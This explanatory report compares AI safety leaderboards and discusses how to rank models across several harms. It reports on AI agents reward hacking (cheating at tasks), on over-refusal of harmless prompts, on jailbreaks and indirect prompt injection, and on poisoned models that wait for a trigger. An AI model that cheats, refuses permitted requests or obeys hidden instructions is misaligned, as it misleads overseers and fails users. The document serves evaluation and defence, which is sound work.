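When Microsoft launched its safety rankings in June 2025, Liu conceded that no open-source benchmark could represent a model's safety in every scenario. The company still published an overall safety ranking, along with five narrower leaderboards. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the platform, now called Foundry, repeated the warning and explained how the company runs each leaderboard.

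| Leaderboard | Test data | Measure | Better result | Microsoft's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful behavior | HarmBench, standard requests | Attack success rate | Lower | Off |
| Contextually harmful behavior | HarmBench, contextual requests | Attack success rate | Lower | Off |
| Copyright violations | HarmBench, copyright requests | Attack success rate | Lower | Off |
| Knowledge in sensitive domains | WMDP | Accuracy | Lower, for safety | On |
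| Toxicity detection | ToxiGen | F1 score | Higher | Off |

The three HarmBench boards measure harmful output in response to standard, contextual and copyright requests. A standard request stands on its own, while a contextual one comes with background material, such as a description of a company's network attached to a request for help breaking into it. The copyright requests are for text like song lyrics and passages from books.

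WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers would be useful to someone planning an attack. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes it as a test of what models know about dual-use subjects, not of how well their safeguards resist misuse. A model that knows a lot of chemistry but never helps an attacker will therefore look more dangerous on WMDP than a model that knows almost nothing and refuses nothing.

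The knowledge board is still useful for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing, and its knowledge may then be a better guide to the danger than its earlier behavior. But the same knowledge is useful to chemists and security engineers, so a buyer in one of those fields might want a high score.

ToxiGen measures a model's skill at telling subtly hateful sentences about 13 minority groups from harmless ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of flagged sentences that are toxic, and the share of toxic sentences that the model flags. On a test with 100 toxic sentences and 100 harmless ones, a model that flags all 200 has rates of 50% and 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. A model that flags 50 of the toxic sentences and nothing else has rates of 100% and 50%, and also gets 0.67. If a website used them to moderate comments, the first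 would delete every comment and the second would leave half the toxic comments up.

This board is worth consulting when a company is choosing a model to moderate comments, but it offers very little help in choosing a chatbot, because a model can recognize hate speech and still write it.

An average of these five scores would be meaningless, and Microsoft doesn't compute one. Its overall safety ranking uses only HarmBench. Liu explains that Microsoft aggregates the attack success rates across the three groups of requests, so the ranking covers only three of the five leaderboards.

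Neither Liu nor the documentation gives the weights, which could affect the ranking. HarmBench has 400 text requests: 200 standard, 100 contextual and 100 about copyright. Copyright would count for a quarter of the score if Microsoft pools all the failures, or a third if it averages the three categories' failure rates. The table shows how two invented models would score under each method.

| | Model A | Model B |
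|---|---|---|
| Standard failures | 10% | 25% |
| Contextual failures | 10% | 25% |
| Copyright failures | 50% | 10% |
| All failures counted together | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Average of the three rates | 23.3% | 20.0% |

Model A is safer by one method and model B by the other. A hospital that doesn't expect anyone to ask its chatbot for song lyrics can avoid this problem by reading only the standard and contextual boards, where model A is far ahead. This is the best argument for separate boards, and it applies even though the boards and the overall ranking come from the same data.

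### Direct requests and persistent attackers

The measure on the HarmBench leaderboards is called attack success rate, but Microsoft sends each harmful request directly, without a jailbreak or any other attack. HELM Safety uses HarmBench in the same way, and the order of some models there changed once researchers added an automated attack.

In a newer study, covered in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tried to get harmful answers from 15 commercial models. It used single messages and then longer conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. Cisco found that the models did not rank consistently across the two methods. SC Media gives the attack success rates for both methods for five of the models.

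| Model | Attacks that succeeded in one message (%) | Attacks that succeeded in a conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1 | 88.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

Amazon's Nova Micro is easily the worst of the five in single messages but third in conversations, well ahead of Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 and Claude also change places, but that could be chance, because Cisco held only about 97 conversations per model (1,456 in total), too few to establish a gap of 8.5 points. SC Media may also have picked these five models because the contrasts were striking.

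A model's settings also affect its results. When Cisco turned on Grok's reasoning mode, the success rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A leaderboard entry labeled only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could refer to either result.

Microsoft's leaderboards are therefore a reasonable guide to what a model does when someone simply asks for something harmful. This happens in practice, since many people with bad intentions won't take the time to work out an attack. But a company whose chatbot will face determined attackers can't assume that the same models will rank highest in that scenario.

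### Enkrypt AI's criticisms

A month after the launch, the security company Enkrypt AI published a critique, *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025). Enkrypt AI sells tools for testing and filtering AI models and runs its own safety leaderboard, which the critique recommends. Readers therefore have reason to check its claims, most of which are easy to check against Microsoft's documentation.

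| Enkrypt AI's criticism | Microsoft's documentation | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No tests for demographic bias, self-harm or insecure code | None of these is among the seven HarmBench categories listed, and ToxiGen tests only detection | Yes, though "general harm" might include some self-harm |
| No tests for weapons, illegal drugs or planning crimes | HarmBench covers chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities | Mostly not |
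| No jailbreaks or other attacks | Microsoft confirms this | Yes |
| Filters on for some boards and off for others | On for WMDP, off for HarmBench and ToxiGen | Yes, but it matters little |
| Every violation counts the same | The attack success rate has no weights for severity | Yes |
| Developers can train on the public questions | The datasets are public, and Microsoft warns about this kind of inflation | Yes |
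| No margins of error | The documentation describes none | Yes |
| Boards still a "preview" with no service guarantee | Microsoft confirms this | True, but a service guarantee wouldn't make the scores more accurate |

Microsoft treats all the models on a given board alike, so their results can be compared, although Enkrypt AI argues that the inconsistent filters make this impossible. Comparing a WMDP accuracy with a HarmBench failure rate would make no sense even if the filter settings matched. The filters probably have little effect on WMDP, because they detect violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, and Microsoft notes that they don't target biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The settings matter more to a buyer who plans to leave the filters on, because the HarmBench boards will tend to overstate how often her chatbot fails.

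Enkrypt AI also complains that Microsoft doesn't test for data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. A poisoned model might behave perfectly until a particular trigger appears, so a benchmark of ordinary harmful requests would probably miss it. The complaint is fair, but it would apply to almost any safety leaderboard.

Enkrypt AI's own leaderboard covers bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code and weapons of mass destruction. It would fill the worst gaps in Microsoft's coverage. Enkrypt AI criticized Microsoft for lacking margins of error and severity weights, but doesn't mention either for its own scores.

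### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI built its leaderboard around someone deliberately seeking a model's help to cause mass harm, a much narrower scenario than Microsoft's. In July 2026 it tested four models against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions.

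They were looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI then ranked the models by how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
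| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that works in every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Two models can have the same attack success rate even if only one of them has a universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester tries 100 jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests for each model. On the first model, ten jailbreaks work on every request and the other 90 never work. On the second, each jailbreak works on only ten requests. Both models have an attack success rate of 10%. But an attacker who tries jailbreaks at random on the first model will need about ten attempts to find one that works on every request, which costs around $50 if each attempt costs $5. On the second model, none of the 100 jailbreaks works on every request, however much the attacker spends.

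This difference matters most to someone who needs many answers in a row, such as a person building a weapon. When one answer is enough to do the damage, as with a fake nude or a threatening letter, the second model is as dangerous as the first. The measure suits the threats FAR.AI chose, but it would be a poor way to rank models on harassment.

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards also separates models that would tie if scored only on whether they can be broken. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team eventually broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested, but that doing so had become much harder.

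FAR.AI discloses most of the ranking's limits. The $14,000 is a lower bound for both leaders, so it can't show which of them is safer. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also held some attacks back. A clean result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

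Because of the three-quarters threshold, a model could also look unbreakable even if hundreds of attacks each worked on 70% of requests. The ranking doesn't measure over-refusal either.

FAR.AI points out that an attacker will probably try another model if one refuses, so the danger to the public depends mostly on the available model with the weakest safeguards. A bank that picks Claude over Grok keeps attackers from misusing the bank's chatbot, but they can still spend $24 to break Grok. The ranking is therefore more useful to governments and developers than to most buyers, which fits FAR.AI's decision to publish a minimum standard for safeguards alongside it.

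### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, takes separate boards much further, with 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Five areas cover general risks, such as data protection and bias. The other four cover catastrophic risks: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

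The tracker's front page gives no overall score or rank. Each benchmark has its own ranking of models, and each of 78 models has a report that lists its results separately. Three of the newest reports include the same three benchmarks.

| Model | Chemical misuse (%) | Biological misuse (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
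| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Lower is safer in all three columns, and the models are in the same order in each. A buyer who cared only about these risks could rank the models without a formula to combine the columns, although the gaps between the two OpenAI models are small.

#### Cheating and hijacking

The ranking of models seems to change between reward hacking and indirect prompt injection. Reward hacking is cheating at a task, while in indirect prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. News reports on the tracker's launch named only the best and worst models on each benchmark, and these were mostly different models from one benchmark to the next. The figures below come from the tracker, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher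 Scores*.

| Developer | Reward hacking (% of runs) | Prompt injection (% broken within 15 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 | No figure |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both 4.1 | Close behind Google |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9 | No figure |
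| Moonshot | Among the worst | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 |
| Nvidia | Among the worst | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 |

Google had the two best models on prompt injection, but OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking. Nvidia and Moonshot did badly on both. The weak developers were therefore roughly the same on the two benchmarks, but the strongest developer was different.

This is weak evidence about any particular model. Google's reward hacking results alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't infer Argon's rate from Flash's. Most of the contrasts in these figures are between different models, though Fakti may well be right that performance can vary a lot with the type of test.

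#### Gaps in the table

Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical and biological misuse but only 20 on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon's has eight. An overall ranking based on each model's average result would compare models on different sets of tests, and a model could rank higher simply because nobody had run it on a hard test.

Tenth place is a good result on a leaderboard with 54 entries but average on one with 20.

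#### How many tries the attacker gets

The percentages on the boards also measure different things. On the chemical and biological benchmarks, they are the chance that a model breaks within one attempt, while on prompt injection they are the chance that it breaks within 15. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on chemical misuse and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection is therefore much larger than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 59% of the time.

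Real attempts aren't independent, so nobody can convert one figure into the other this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack broke through Claude Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%, so some of the model's defenses evidently held however often the attacker tried.

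The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in every situation, while another always fails in 5% of situations and never fails in the rest. The first model looks safer on a single attempt, but over 15 attempts its chance of failing at least once rises to about 26%, while the second model's stays at 5%. An agent that reads email from strangers faces repeated attempts, because an attacker can send it as many messages as he likes.

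Results from different months raise a similar problem. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's figure is lower than the 2.3% that iAfrica gave for the best model in December. However, Gray Swan's changelog lists a version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the two sets of results may not be comparable, despite appearing under nearly the same name.

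#### Who pays for the tests

Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings, and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings they can cite when they release a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators in general have much less power than the AI companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

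NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the benchmarks and also makes the Nemotron models that the tracker ranks. The published results show no obvious favoritism. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, and it was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public contest that November. But prompt injection doesn't seem to be one of the 12 joint benchmarks, which are the ones to check for NVIDIA's influence.

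Gray Swan's own products may create a more direct conflict of interest. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet," the name it has used for its own hardened models. When a company ranks its own product against others, outsiders need to be able to check the ranking, and private test questions make that harder.

Gray Swan also lists HarmBench and WMDP among its researchers' work in *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. Four of Microsoft's five leaderboards are based on those two tests, so the two companies' assessments are less independent than a buyer who consults both might think.

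### What a buyer gains

The main advantage of separate boards is that readers can more easily see what the publisher tested. A reader of Microsoft's list can see that it has no board for self-harm. The same gap is much harder to spot in a single overall score.

Separate boards are also more useful to people who know how they will use a model. A firm building an assistant that reads customers' email can start with the prompt injection board, while one that wants an agent to write software unsupervised can start with reward hacking. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know how well the model behaves by default. Such a company can ignore results for models that depend on their developer's filters.

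Separate leaderboards work only if each board's name matches its contents. Microsoft calls its boards scenarios, but "copyright violations" is a kind of harm, and all three HarmBench boards use the same setup, a direct request to a model without tools. A buyer who sees three boards might think Microsoft had tested models in three different situations.

Each board's score is also an average, so it can hide differences just as an overall score does. Microsoft's knowledge board averages accuracy on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that scores 90%, 60% and 30% on the three subjects would tie with one that scores 30%, 60% and 90%, because both average 60%. Someone worried about pandemics would see a tie even though the first model answers three times as many biology questions correctly. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rate is a mean over 25 situations, so a rate of 4% could mean that an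 agent cheats occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others.

Publishers could divide the boards further, but each division leaves fewer test results per board. Even then, a clinic in Warsaw that wants a Polish-speaking assistant for diabetes patients won't find a leaderboard for that use, and the nearest one may not help much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Microsoft therefore advises customers to run their own evaluations on their own data.

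Even two leaderboards for the same scenario may give different results. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety launched CheatBench, which also measures how often agents cheat. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, so any OpenAI model on that board must have cheated at least 39% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both stayed below 10%. An academic test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 older models.

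The tasks tempt models to cheat in different ways, so these results don't contradict each other. Claude is among the models least inclined to cheat in all of them, and Grok is near the bottom of both newer boards. But if a buyer saw only one board, their impression of how often OpenAI's models cheat would depend heavily on which board it was.

### What a developer gains

More leaderboards give developers more chances to find a flattering one. Suppose 20 equally safe models take 17 unrelated tests and luck alone decides the rankings. Each model has about a 58% chance of coming first on at least one test and a 94% chance of placing in the top three on at least one. Real test results are partly correlated, which lowers these chances, but developers can also search other companies' leaderboards.

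xAI could do this now. The security company F5 ranks Grok 4.7, at its high setting, third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs. An advertisement that called it one of the three most secure models would be accurate about F5's ranking and would tell a buyer nothing about the cheating.

An overall ranking makes it harder for a developer to advertise only a model's best result, since each model has only one position to quote. But several organizations publish overall rankings, and a developer can still pick among those. A publisher of separate boards can help by printing all of a model's results on one page, as Gray Swan does, so that readers who check an advertised result also see the bad ones.

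### Combining the boards anyway

Most buyers care about more than one leaderboard. A firm that wants an assistant to read customers' email and keep its accounts might have to choose between a model that rarely follows hidden instructions but often cheats at its work and one with the opposite weaknesses. The firm then has to decide which risk matters more, the same kind of judgment that the publisher avoided by keeping the leaderboards separate.

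The firm is better placed to make it, though. It knows whether the assistant will read messages from strangers or only from staff, in which case prompt injection is a much smaller worry. It also knows whether an accountant will check the books every week, which would reduce the damage from cheating. Gray Swan can't know either about each of its readers, so it would have to make assumptions about both to produce an overall score.

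A small firm may have nobody who can weigh the separate rankings well, and might just count how often each model comes first. That would work badly on Microsoft's leaderboards, because three of the five first places would come from HarmBench, and a model could win another by knowing the least about biology and chemistry. A buyer who doesn't want to weigh the rankings herself needs something between separate rankings and a single total.

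## Comparing models without one overall ranking

Some comparisons between models need no weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A buyer can then rule out the dominated model, however she weighs fraud against self-harm.

### Dominance and charts with two scores

Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark suits this kind of comparison because it gives each model two scores. Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent and the harmless one asks for a protocol for aspirin.

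Experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, such as whether the response gives specific quantities. Three language models answer these questions for each response, and the majority answer counts. The tested model's risk score is the share of "yes" answers, averaged over all the prompts. Its over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

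Scale AI plots the two scores on a chart with four quadrants.

| | Low over-refusal | High over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | The ideal, e.g. Claude Opus 4 | Safe but overly cautious, e.g. Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| High risk | Useful but easy to misuse, e.g. DeepSeek R1 | Bad at both, e.g. Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The lines between the quadrants mark the median scores of the study's 26 models, 44.4 for risk and 3.2 for over-refusal. "High" over-refusal therefore means refusing more than about three harmless prompts in 100. OpenAI's o1, which refuses about five, falls in the same quadrant as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refuses 21. If Scale AI added enough cautious models to the chart, o1 would move into the ideal quadrant with the same scores.

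The leaderboard built on these results turns the chart back into a ranking by risk alone, with over-refusal shown alongside but given no weight. On Scale AI's original list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place, though a program that refused everything would rank above both. Claude has a risk score of 12.96 and an over-refusal score of 21.07, while o3 has 16.01 and 7.42, so neither is better on both measures.

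*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of help with cyberattacks, avoids that problem with a single figure for refusal quality. It adds the share of acceptable requests that a model answers to the share of risky requests that it refuses, then subtracts 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. But the formula gives the two rates equal weight. If Scale AI ranked the models it tested by the sum of their two scores, which is roughly equivalent to this formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from first place to ninth. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a version of Scale AI's benchmark adapted to South Korea, weights the questions about harmful answers by severity but still reports over-refusal separately.

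Removing only the dominated models cuts Scale AI's original list from 26 models to eight. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, is removed because o1 is better on both scores. DeepSeek R1 has the highest risk score on the list, 74.39, but it refuses the smallest share of harmless prompts, 0.49%, so no model dominates it. Claude Sonnet 4 remains only because its over-refusal score is 0.01 points lower than o1's, a smaller difference than a single refusal would make. A buyer would do better to treat such small differences as ties.

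Microsoft's chart of quality and safety, which Liu introduced, uses the attack success rate on HarmBench as its safety score. A buyer can rule out any model that another beats on both axes, but neither axis measures over-refusal, because the quality index covers reasoning, coding, mathematics and knowledge. A model that refused a nurse's questions about overdoses could still score very well on both. Each axis also combines many results, so a model can beat another on both and still help with weapons more often.

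#### Why dominance becomes rare

The more dimensions a profile has, the less often one model dominates another. Suppose a profile has k dimensions that are unrelated and never produce ties, so each of two models has an even chance of being ahead on any one of them. The chance that one particular model is ahead on all k is (1/2)^k. The other model has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates is

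2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

The chance that one model in a pair dominates the other is 50% for two unrelated dimensions, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a tester measuring ten unrelated harms should expect dominance in fewer than one pair.

Real dimensions are usually related, which can make dominance more or less common than the formula gives for unrelated ones. The SEAM agents' results on different harms rise and fall together, and one agent dominates the other in 14 of the 21 pairs with published results (67%), compared with 3% for six unrelated dimensions. In FORTRESS, models with less risk tend to refuse more harmless prompts, and one model dominates the other in 67 of the 325 pairs (21%), compared with 50% for two unrelated dimensions.

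Dominance therefore helps most when the dimensions are different kinds of harm that rise and fall together. It is least useful for the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, where buyers probably most want guidance.

### Minimum standards

A buyer who finds DeepSeek R1 still on her list can remove it by setting a minimum safety standard. She excludes every model that does too badly on a grave harm, however well it does elsewhere, then compares the rest on whatever else matters to her. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) similarly suggested that Microsoft's customers apply a "safety veto" to models with high attack success rates in their own area of risk. If the buyer rejected every FORTRESS model with a risk score above 30, six of the eight undominated models would remain. If she also rejected models that refuse more than 10% of harmless prompts, she would lose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving five.

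*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI has proposed for the whole industry. The standard covers the same weapons and cyber threats as FAR.AI's leaderboard. A model meets it only if no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a specified family can reliably get usable help from the model. The family consists of 67 techniques and their combinations. Most of the techniques were adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI used the same family in its leaderboard tests, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard.

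Failing this standard is more informative than passing it. A model that fails has a weakness that other developers already know how to fix. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the family. These include all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which FAR.AI left for later versions. The standard also doesn't cover other kinds of misuse, or harm a model causes without being misused.

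A model that passes may still be vulnerable to many jailbreaks within the family tested. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each model. Even if none of 1,000 representative combinations works reliably, up to 0.3% of the family, or about 300,000 jailbreaks, still could (at 95% confidence).

#### Who sets the floor

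FAR.AI based its floor on defenses that several leading developers already use. A developer that fails can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet, and the floor can rise as the industry improves. But common practice doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' published safety plans, and the best scored 34%. Even a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

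A government could instead start from the amount of harm it is willing to tolerate. However, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems. A government that did so would also adopt FAR.AI's choice of harms and attacks, and its three-quarters threshold for calling a jailbreak universal.

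#### Models close to the line

A minimum score can separate nearly identical models, as can the cutoff between two letter grades. If a buyer requires safe answers to 95% of 500 weapons prompts, a model with 476 safe answers passes and one with 474 fails. A model whose true rate of safe answers was exactly 95% would pass about half the time.

The buyer can reduce the risk of wrongly accepting a model by adding a safety margin. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate of safe answers is above 95%, she would need about 484 safe answers out of 500. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins, and that developers often leave them out of their own risk thresholds. Even with a margin, there is still a sharp cutoff, and a model with 483 safe answers would now fail. For weapons, that is probably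 acceptable. For milder harms, where a slightly worse result does only slightly more damage, an average makes more sense than a cutoff.

Several floors together can also exclude every model. If each of ten floors excluded a fifth of the models at random, only about 11% would pass all ten, so a buyer with eight candidates might have none left. She would then have to decide which floor to lower by weighing one harm against another, which using floors was supposed to avoid.

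### Weights for one deployment

Of two models that pass, each may still score better than the other on some measures. A buyer can then weight the measures for her own use, without claiming that those weights suit anyone else.

Suppose a tutoring service for children and a software company with a coding agent are each choosing between models D and E. Both models have met the minimum safety standard on weapons. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

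| Test | Model D | Model E | Tutoring weight | Coding weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers about self-harm | 98 | 88 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Refusal of sexual content | 96 | 86 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Harmless questions answered | 90 | 96 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Hidden instructions resisted | 80 | 97 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Tasks done without cheating | 78 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Plain average** | **88.4** | **92.4** | | |
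| **Tutoring total** | **93.5** | **90.2** | | |
| **Coding total** | **83.1** | **95.2** | | |

The tutoring service should choose D and the software company should choose E. A public leaderboard that used the plain average would put E first, which would be bad advice for the tutoring service.

The tutoring service can set its weights by counting how often children mention self-harm in their messages, and the software company can set its own by checking how often its agent reads code written by strangers. Each then multiplies that frequency by its own judgment of how severe a failure would be.

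People often choose weights by asking how important each item is, which can mislead them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in an average set how much gain on one item makes up for a loss on another. The tutoring service gives self-harm seven times the weight of hidden instructions, so it would accept a model that was seven points worse at resisting hidden instructions if it was more than one point better on self-harm. If the service wouldn't accept that trade, its weights are wrong.

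The weights also have to change when the product does. Suppose the tutoring service lets its chatbot open web pages and complete assignments with other software. The tests for hidden instructions and cheating then matter more. If their combined weight rises from 10% to about 25%, and the other three weights shrink in proportion, E overtakes D.

Private weights are easy to abuse. A manager who wants the cheaper model can choose weights that favor it after seeing both profiles, so a company should record its weights before it sees the results. Even a company that chooses its weights honestly may ignore people outside it. A tutoring service has little reason to care whether its model can help build a weapon, because its pupils almost never ask, but the public has a strong one. A floor set by someone else can protect the public, while the service chooses its own weights for everything above it.

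### Ranges of ranks

A public leaderboard has thousands of readers with different uses, so its makers can't tailor the weights to one deployment. They can instead try many sets of weights and report the range of ranks each model gets. In the example where a small change of weights reversed the order of three models, each model would then be shown with a wide range instead of a single rank.

Statisticians who rank countries have done this for years. Their composite indicators combine several measures into one index, much as a safety leaderboard combines harms. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre demonstrated the method on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight measures, from patents to schooling. They recalculated the ranking of 23 countries many times. Each time, they chose at random:

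- how to put the measures on a common scale
- which measure to leave out, if any
- whether to combine the measures with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a method based on pairwise votes
- how to set the weights, and which of 20 experts to consult.

For each country they reported the middle result and a range that left out the most extreme 5% at each end. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank, and those in the middle of the ranking moved more than those at the top or bottom. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean, ninth under the voting method and 16th under the geometric mean, which penalized the country's very low figures for internet use and royalties.

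The rule for combining the measures affected the results more than any other choice. When the statisticians used only the arithmetic mean and varied the other choices, the ranking changed much less. So people who agree on how far good results may offset bad ones settle much of the dispute, even if they still disagree about weights.

The same method works on the FORTRESS scores. Suppose reasonable people think risk should count for anywhere from half to all of the total. For six of the 26 models, the table shows the best and worst rank each could get with weights in that range.

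| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 1 | 9 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 1 | 3 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 26 | 26 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 shared first place on Scale AI's list, but o3 is the safer recommendation because it doesn't fall below second in any of the rankings compared. DeepSeek R1 wasn't eliminated by dominance, but it comes last in all of these rankings. It would leave last place only if over-refusal counted for about three quarters of the total score.

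These ranges allow for disagreement about weights but not for sampling error. Scale AI reports a margin of ±2.68 points for o3's risk score and ±2.71 for Claude Sonnet 4's. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, there is about a 15% chance that Claude is actually less risky than o3. A tester could include sampling error by drawing each model's scores at random from within their margins every time she drew a new set of weights. This would widen o3's range.

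AI leaderboards have begun to use parts of this method. On a newer FORTRESS list, Scale AI gives models with similar risk scores the same place, but there are still sharp borders between groups. Six models with scores from 12.40 to 13.72 share third place, while a model with 14.79 is eighth, although its margin of error overlaps with theirs. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of breaking each model in several ways. The estimates differed, but the order of the models didn't. That is reassuring, though they ranked only four models and the gaps between the strong and weak ones were very large.

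Readers can also misinterpret the ranges. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks above o1 at every weight in the example, but their order may look uncertain because both can come third. A publisher can prevent this mistake by also stating how often each model ranks above the models closest to it.

The harder problem is deciding which weights to try. If risk could count for anything from 0% to 100% of the score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 would each range from first place to last, and the table would be nearly useless. If the tester allowed only weights close to her own, every model's rank would look stable. She still has to judge how much risk should count, but she can be much less precise. People who can't agree that risk deserves exactly 70% of the weight might easily agree that it deserves at least half.

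### A summary beside the profile

One objection is that these methods require too much work from readers. A parent choosing a homework app won't look for dominated models, and a journalist on a deadline won't explain a simulation. The OECD's handbook quotes a similar dispute about ranking countries. Supporters of a single index say it attracts the attention of the press, and through the press, policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate measures because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary.

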